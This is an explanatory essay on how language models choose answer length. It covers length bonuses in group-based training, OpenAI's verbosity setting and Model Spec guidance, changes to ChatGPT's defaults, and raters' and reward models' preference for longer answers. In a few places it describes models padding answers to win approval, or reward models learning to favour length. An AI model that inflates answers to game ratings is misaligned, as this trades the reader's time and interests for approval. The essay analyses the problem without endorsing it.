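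Developers can combine a counted length signal with a learned quality score, but adding the two together can distort the judgement of quality. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens when training compares answers within a group, as LARFT does. Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.80, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.68. The mean is 0.73, so training reinforces the second answer. If the first answer gets a bonus of 0.08 for being short, the mean rises to 0.75 and training discourages the second answer, although its quality and length have not changed.

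Weng and colleagues tested an existing method for shortening answers on stored groups of answers. It reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of answers with graded quality scores, but for only 0.3% when they converted the scores to pass or fail. Reversals are more common with graded scores because the answers in a group often differ only slightly in quality.

Their own method first decides from the quality scores alone which answers to reinforce. It then adds a bonus only to better-than-average answers that are shorter than the others in that group. The bonus is larger when the answers in the group are close in quality. On two models, the method shortened answers by about 32% compared with training on quality alone and kept 98% to 102% of the quality gain. Two rival methods kept 68% to 76% at similar lengths. The quality score still comes from a reward model, so if that model scores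 a long answer too highly, training still reinforces the answer, but without the bonus.

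## What happens when nobody states a length

People rarely tell a chatbot how long its answer should be. Only three of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts (0.4%) state a length, and even allowing for sampling error, the share among similar prompts is unlikely to be much above 1%. Training with LIFT had no consistent effect on answers to prompts that don't state a length, so the length of those answers still depends on the model's default.

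The 805 prompts are only a rough guide to everyday use. According to Hu and colleagues, 252 are instructions that people wrote for a research test set, 188 come from OpenAssistant, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness tests, 80 from the Vicuna test set and 156 from Koala, which contains real user queries found online. Many of the people who wrote these prompts did so for a dataset and did not need the answer, whereas someone filling in a form with a 200-word box would probably mention the box. A count of stated lengths also misses looser requests such as "briefly" or "in detail". The share of prompts that state a length may therefore be higher in real conversations, but it would have to be more than a hundred times higher for most users to state one.

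Application developers are a different case, because they write a prompt once and reuse it for thousands of answers. The researchers who asked models for short critiques did this, as did the developers of the search platform Scriptorium. People who read these answers get a length that someone else chose and stated in the prompt.

### A setting for the default length

Developers can also change the default length without naming one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high. Medium applies if the developer chooses nothing. An explicit instruction overrides the setting. If the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay, the answer should have five paragraphs at every level, although the paragraphs may be longer or shorter.

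The announcement includes answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" at all three settings.

| Verbosity | Words | What the answer covers besides why the sky is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87 | Why the sky isn't violet and why sunsets are red |
| Medium | 95 | The same two topics, with a formula for how scattering depends on wavelength |
| High | 260 | The same two topics, plus haze, polarised light, the sky on Mars and the sky without an atmosphere |

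Even the low setting goes beyond the question, which its first 43 words answer completely. The high setting adds new topics instead of padding the old ones, but it omits a point that both shorter answers include, that human eyes are less sensitive to violet. A reader who chose the longest answer to be safe would miss that point. Low and medium differ by only eight words here, though one published example is weak evidence of the usual difference.

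According to OpenAI's help page on response length, verbosity affects how much detail an answer contains but sets no hard limit. Developers can separately cap the number of tokens, which controls cost but can cut an answer off mid-sentence. OpenAI offers no setting for a minimum length and tells developers who need one to put it in the prompt. When length matters, the page recommends instructions such as "Write a 50-word summary", and one example asks for about 80 words with a cap of 120 tokens as a backstop.

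For everything else, the verbosity setting lets a developer use knowledge that the model may lack. A developer can choose low for every request to a voice assistant, for example, or high for a research tool. But the setting is coarse, and the developer chooses it, so readers in a hurry and readers who want everything get the same level within one application unless the developer finds a way to tell them apart.

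### What the Model Spec asks for

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, also describes the default length OpenAI wants. The October 2025 version includes a guideline on length, "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" (OpenAI, 2025).

The guideline gives three reasons for longer answers. Answers should be detailed, informative and educational, the model should take on laborious tasks without complaint, and it should deliver something ready to use, such as a complete email, rather than a fragment the user has to finish. It gives two reasons for shorter answers. The model can output only a limited number of tokens per message and should avoid being cut off, and uninformative or redundant text wastes the user's time and the developer's money.

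These reasons discourage padding, but they don't help much when a reader wants a shorter answer. An extra paragraph of true and relevant detail isn't redundant, so none of the reasons for brevity excludes it, and the call for thoroughness favours it. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI asks for shorter answers when the user wants to chat, has a simple factual question or is trying out ideas. These instructions come closer to reflecting what the reader wants, but the model has to recognise the situation from the message.

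The examples under the guideline mostly warn against doing too little. In one, a user asks for a list of the weeks between two dates about five months apart. The model should give the full list, and offering to give only the number of weeks is a violation. In another, the developer has capped the output at 1,024 tokens and the user wants changes throughout a longer code file. The model should explain the limit, deliver the first part and offer to continue. Refusing, running out of tokens and abridging the file are all violations. The token cap here is a practical obstacle to work around, unlike a length instruction, which describes what the reader wants.

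OpenAI ranks every instruction by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, then system messages, developers' instructions and users' instructions. A developer's request for two sentences normally outranks a user's request for an essay. Guidelines, including the one on length, rank below all of these. A user can override a guideline without mentioning it, through the context of the request, background knowledge or earlier conversations. OpenAI prefers to make as many defaults as possible guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic.

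OpenAI also explains why it writes defaults down. A request for code, for example, doesn't say whether the user wants an explanation or just something that runs. OpenAI thinks that having the model work this out from general principles each time would be impractical and would make it less predictable. The same reasoning applies to length, since a written default serves some people badly but everyone can learn what to expect from it.

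Spoken answers have their own guidelines, which say they should be conversational and no longer than is reasonable for speech. OpenAI illustrates this with a question about the point of Asteroids Deluxe, an old arcade game that seems to the user much like its predecessor. The approved reply has 61 words, while the rejected one has 129 and recites the game's history before ending with a question. At an ordinary speaking pace, they would take roughly 25 and 50 seconds.

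### The revision of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models must understand people's intentions as well as interpret their specific instructions. This matters for length because most requests don't specify one.

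The revision also removed most of the detailed style guidance, which covered warmth, formatting and length, so the length guideline may have been among the rules removed. OpenAI's short notice, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, doesn't list those rules. Nor do Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) and KIberblick's German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

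The general direction is clearer. According to KIberblick, style should now depend more on the user's preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) points out that guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override. The model's own judgement of each user would have replaced the length guideline if OpenAI removed it, and could still override it if OpenAI kept it.

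The document describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so. Anthropic was more direct with Claude 3, putting its length rule in the system prompt.

### Changes to the default in ChatGPT

Companies also change the default by updating the model. Four such changes since 2025 concern the length of ChatGPT's answers or what comes first in them. The first three are in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the last is in the notices that Releasebot collects.

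| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model, less than a week after release, that was meant to improve the length of answers | Monitoring tools detected more content flags |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant puts the most important information first more reliably | Better style and quality |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant gives fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers | Better style and quality |
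| October 2026 | GPT-6 gives more concise answers to people on the Free and Go plans and people who aren't signed in | None |

The stated reason for the June 2025 withdrawal was the content flags, not complaints about length. A change intended to affect only length had evidently affected something else as well. Lamparth and colleagues found similar side effects with a per-token penalty.

The two 2026 changes that directly concern length both made answers shorter, which suggests OpenAI thought its earlier defaults were too long. It published no measurements with either change, so outsiders cannot tell how much shorter the answers became or whether users preferred them.

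The October change also shows that a default length may have little to do with the reader. OpenAI left the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged, so two people who type the same question can get answers of different lengths because one of them pays more. Free users may want shorter answers, but shorter answers also cost OpenAI less to produce. OpenAI hasn't published a reason, so the change isn't good evidence of what free users want.

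The evidence about speed is better. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spends reasoning before it answers because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It made another small cut in February after more testing. Shorter answers also arrive sooner, so some users may like them for that reason alone. Comparisons between two finished answers don't account for the wait.

### Whether raters want length or information

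If raters choose longer answers because they contain more, a longer default may be what people want. Hu and colleagues built their study around this possibility. They assume that the quality of an answer has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Here $z$ is the answer and $x$ is the prompt. The first part, $D$, is desirability, or how acceptable the answer is regardless of its length, including qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone. The second part, $H$, is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured as an entropy (a statistical measure of variety). Repeating an answer three times makes it longer without adding to $H$.

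A GPT-4 judge also compared GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers in five length bands with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The fourth column is calculated from their figures.

| Requested range | Average words | Information mass | Information gained per 100 extra words | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 | 364 | – | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 | 414 | 24 | 47.3% |
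| 400–600 words | 541 | 435 | 11 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 447 | 8 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 456 | 4 | 67.0% |

Longer answers did carry more information, but each further 100 words added less. The judge still preferred longer answers up to about 700 words, nearly twice the ordinary length. Beyond that, its preference for them began to weaken, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a loss of desirability, such as weaker consistency. The judge reads without effort, but a person who has to spend a few minutes on an answer might well stop at 350 words, having already read most of the information. Entropy also measures variety rather than usefulness, so some of the gain may be facts that the reader didn't need.

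Human raters preferred longer answers even more strongly than the judge did. They chose GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers less often than the judge did, and the same was true when the researchers compared concise answers from two other models with GPT-4's ordinary ones.

| Model that wrote the concise answers | Chosen by people | Chosen by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 9.2% | 13.2% |

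This weakens the idea that a preference for long answers is mainly a quirk of automated judges, but it is not strong evidence of what users want. The 25 raters were professionals or researchers in the technology industry with expertise in language models, and they were judging answers to other people's questions. They chose which of two answers addressed the question more accurately, which may have encouraged them to reward completeness. They had to read both answers anyway, so picking the longer one took them no extra time.

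Raters didn't always choose the longer answer, either. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the request was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. The judge chose an answer of more than 575 words, while people chose a much shorter one. The researchers comment that such a simple question didn't need so much text. They chose this example to show the judge's weakness, so we can't infer from it how often people and judges disagree, but it does suggest that the length people want depends on the question.

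Reward models trained on such ratings seem to learn the average preference and miss the exceptions. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models in common use in 2024. All ten gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed ones the highest. For nine of them, the score rose more from concise to ordinary than from ordinary to detailed. A language model trained against any of the ten would have an incentive to write longer answers whenever the prompt doesn't state a length.

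Researchers disagree about whether the preference for longer answers in human data is a mistake. Zhao and colleagues blame it on imperfect rating criteria and uneven rater quality. Hu and colleagues think that people may generally prefer more detail, and that it is too simple to trace the preference to length alone. Both explanations could hold in the same dataset. A rater may want the fuller of two answers about tax law, then pick the fuller answer to a question about a tweet out of habit.

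### Supplying the length from context

The strongest reply to the problem of unstated lengths is that users often indicate the length they want in other ways. A model may know the device it is running on, the application the user has open, the task and what the user asked for last week. With enough of this information, nobody would need to write "180 words or less".

Models don't have to guess all of the context. OpenAI tells its models, in a system message, when a conversation is taking place by voice, and also tells them when a developer has set a token cap other than the usual one. The two people who ask about Coco Gauff, one through a voice assistant and one on a laptop, would then get different answers without stating a length. The model can infer from the device that a spoken reply should be short enough to listen to, but somebody still has to decide whether that means 60 words or 130.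 The voice guidelines specify only a "reasonable duration".

The task and the user's history are harder to use because the model has to interpret them. Two of the methods discussed earlier try to do this during training. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* uses what Zhao and colleagues call a prompt analyzer to adjust the influence of length for each request, based on the prompt alone.

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* adds the missing instruction automatically. It extracts features from human preference pairs, meaning the qualities that seem to have made people prefer one answer, and trains a classifier to predict which features suit a prompt. During later rounds of training, it assigns features to each new prompt, keeping the overall mix close to the mix in the human data, and adds them to the system prompt. The language model learns to follow a description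 of what the user probably wants instead of drifting towards whatever most raters liked. This shortened answers more than length penalties did.

The method makes the unstated preference explicit, so it has much of the advantage of a length instruction. But it keeps the mix of features found in the human data, including any preference for length that the raters shouldn't have had. Since it works from the prompt, it can't distinguish two people who type the same words for different reasons.

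History could distinguish them, and OpenAI's revised rules say how a model should use it. KIberblick reports several that bear on length:

- A request made once, in one situation, is not a lasting preference unless the user says so. Someone who asked for 50 words on Monday shouldn't get 50 words for the rest of the month.
- A preference that the model has inferred never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. A stated length therefore always beats a guess from that user's past behaviour.
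- The model should keep what the user said apart from what it concluded for itself.
- When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive to get wrong, the model should disclose its assumption or ask.

The last rule works poorly for length. Asking makes sense before paying an invoice whose bank details have changed, which is OpenAI's example. But if the user wants to know why the sky is blue, answering "How long should this be?" would take them nearly as long as reading a short explanation.

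Another rule that is difficult to satisfy for length is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Someone who receives 80 words because of past requests for brevity can't see the 300-word answer that the model didn't write. They can ask how the model used their history, and it should answer truthfully, but they would first have to suspect that their history had affected the answer.

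### When the guess is itself a learned preference

The objection to inferring length from context is that a model has to learn what the context implies, possibly from the same kind of ratings that produced the bias. For example, suppose that 60 of 100 users want a long answer and 40 want a short one, but nobody says so. The system can see who is on a phone. Of the 40 users who want short answers, 28 are on phones, compared with 18 of the 60 who want long ones.

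| Rule the system follows | Phone users who get the length they want (of 46) | Others who get the length they want (of 54) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers for everyone | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Short answers on phones, long answers elsewhere | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| The majority choice in ratings from each group, with some length bias | 18 | 42 | 60 |

Making good use of a user's device to choose the response length raises the number of users who get a suitable length from 60 to 70. Twenty-eight users now get the short answer they wanted, but 18 who were content with the long default get too little because they are on a phone.

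In the last row, the system learns the rule from ratings. Suppose that 7 of the 28 phone users who want short answers still pick the longer one when they rate a pair, because it looks more thorough. Phone users' ratings then favour long answers by 25 to 21. The system learns to give phone users long answers too, so a modest bias among raters cancels the whole benefit of knowing the device.

The bias doesn't always cancel the benefit of context. If the device were a stronger sign, with 36 of the 40 users who want short answers and 6 of the 60 who want long ones on phones, the same bias would leave 27 phone users choosing short answers and 15 choosing long ones, and the system would learn the right rule. Context helps most where the wish for a short answer is obvious, as with a spoken reply. It helps least in the ordinary case of a typed question, where the signs are weak and a small bias can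 reverse the conclusion.

A system could also learn from what users do instead of how they rate answers. When someone interrupts a spoken answer or writes "shorter, please", that is evidence the answer was too long, and raters' preference for thoroughness can't distort it. But this evidence comes mostly from people who complain. Someone who skims a long answer and moves on leaves little trace, so a lack of complaints could mean that the length was right or that the reader gave up.

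OpenAI recognises part of this danger. In passages of the revised Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model fails its users if it optimises for their immediate approval, and also if it privately decides what they really want and puts its own judgement in place of theirs. Padding an answer because padding tends to impress readers is an example of the first failure. Cutting every answer to 80 words because readers ought to value their time would be an example of the second.

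### Short answers with more on request

When a model doesn't know what length the reader wants, it should arguably err on the side of brevity, because a response that is too short is easier to correct than one that is too long. A reader who wants more can ask for it, and so tell the model what they want, whereas a reader who gets too much has already spent time on it before finding out. OpenAI's changes in 2026 also moved toward shorter responses.

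The argument assumes that readers can tell when something is missing. The applicant in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, who would benefit from a grant for low-income students, can't ask about a grant they have never heard of, and a short answer that leaves it out looks complete. Brevity therefore mostly helps readers who already know the basics and hurts those who know least about the subject. On medical questions, an omitted warning could matter much more than a wasted minute. But the study of clinical cases described earlier suggests that longer answers aren't automatically safer.

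A model can reduce this problem by mentioning what it has left out. "There are also grants for students from low-income families" takes nine words and is enough for the applicant to ask the next question. A useful mention states the fact and leaves only the details for later, so the reader can decide whether to go on without guessing what was omitted. Vague teasers are annoying, and in March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on those at the end of answers, such as promises to reveal three more things if the user is interested.
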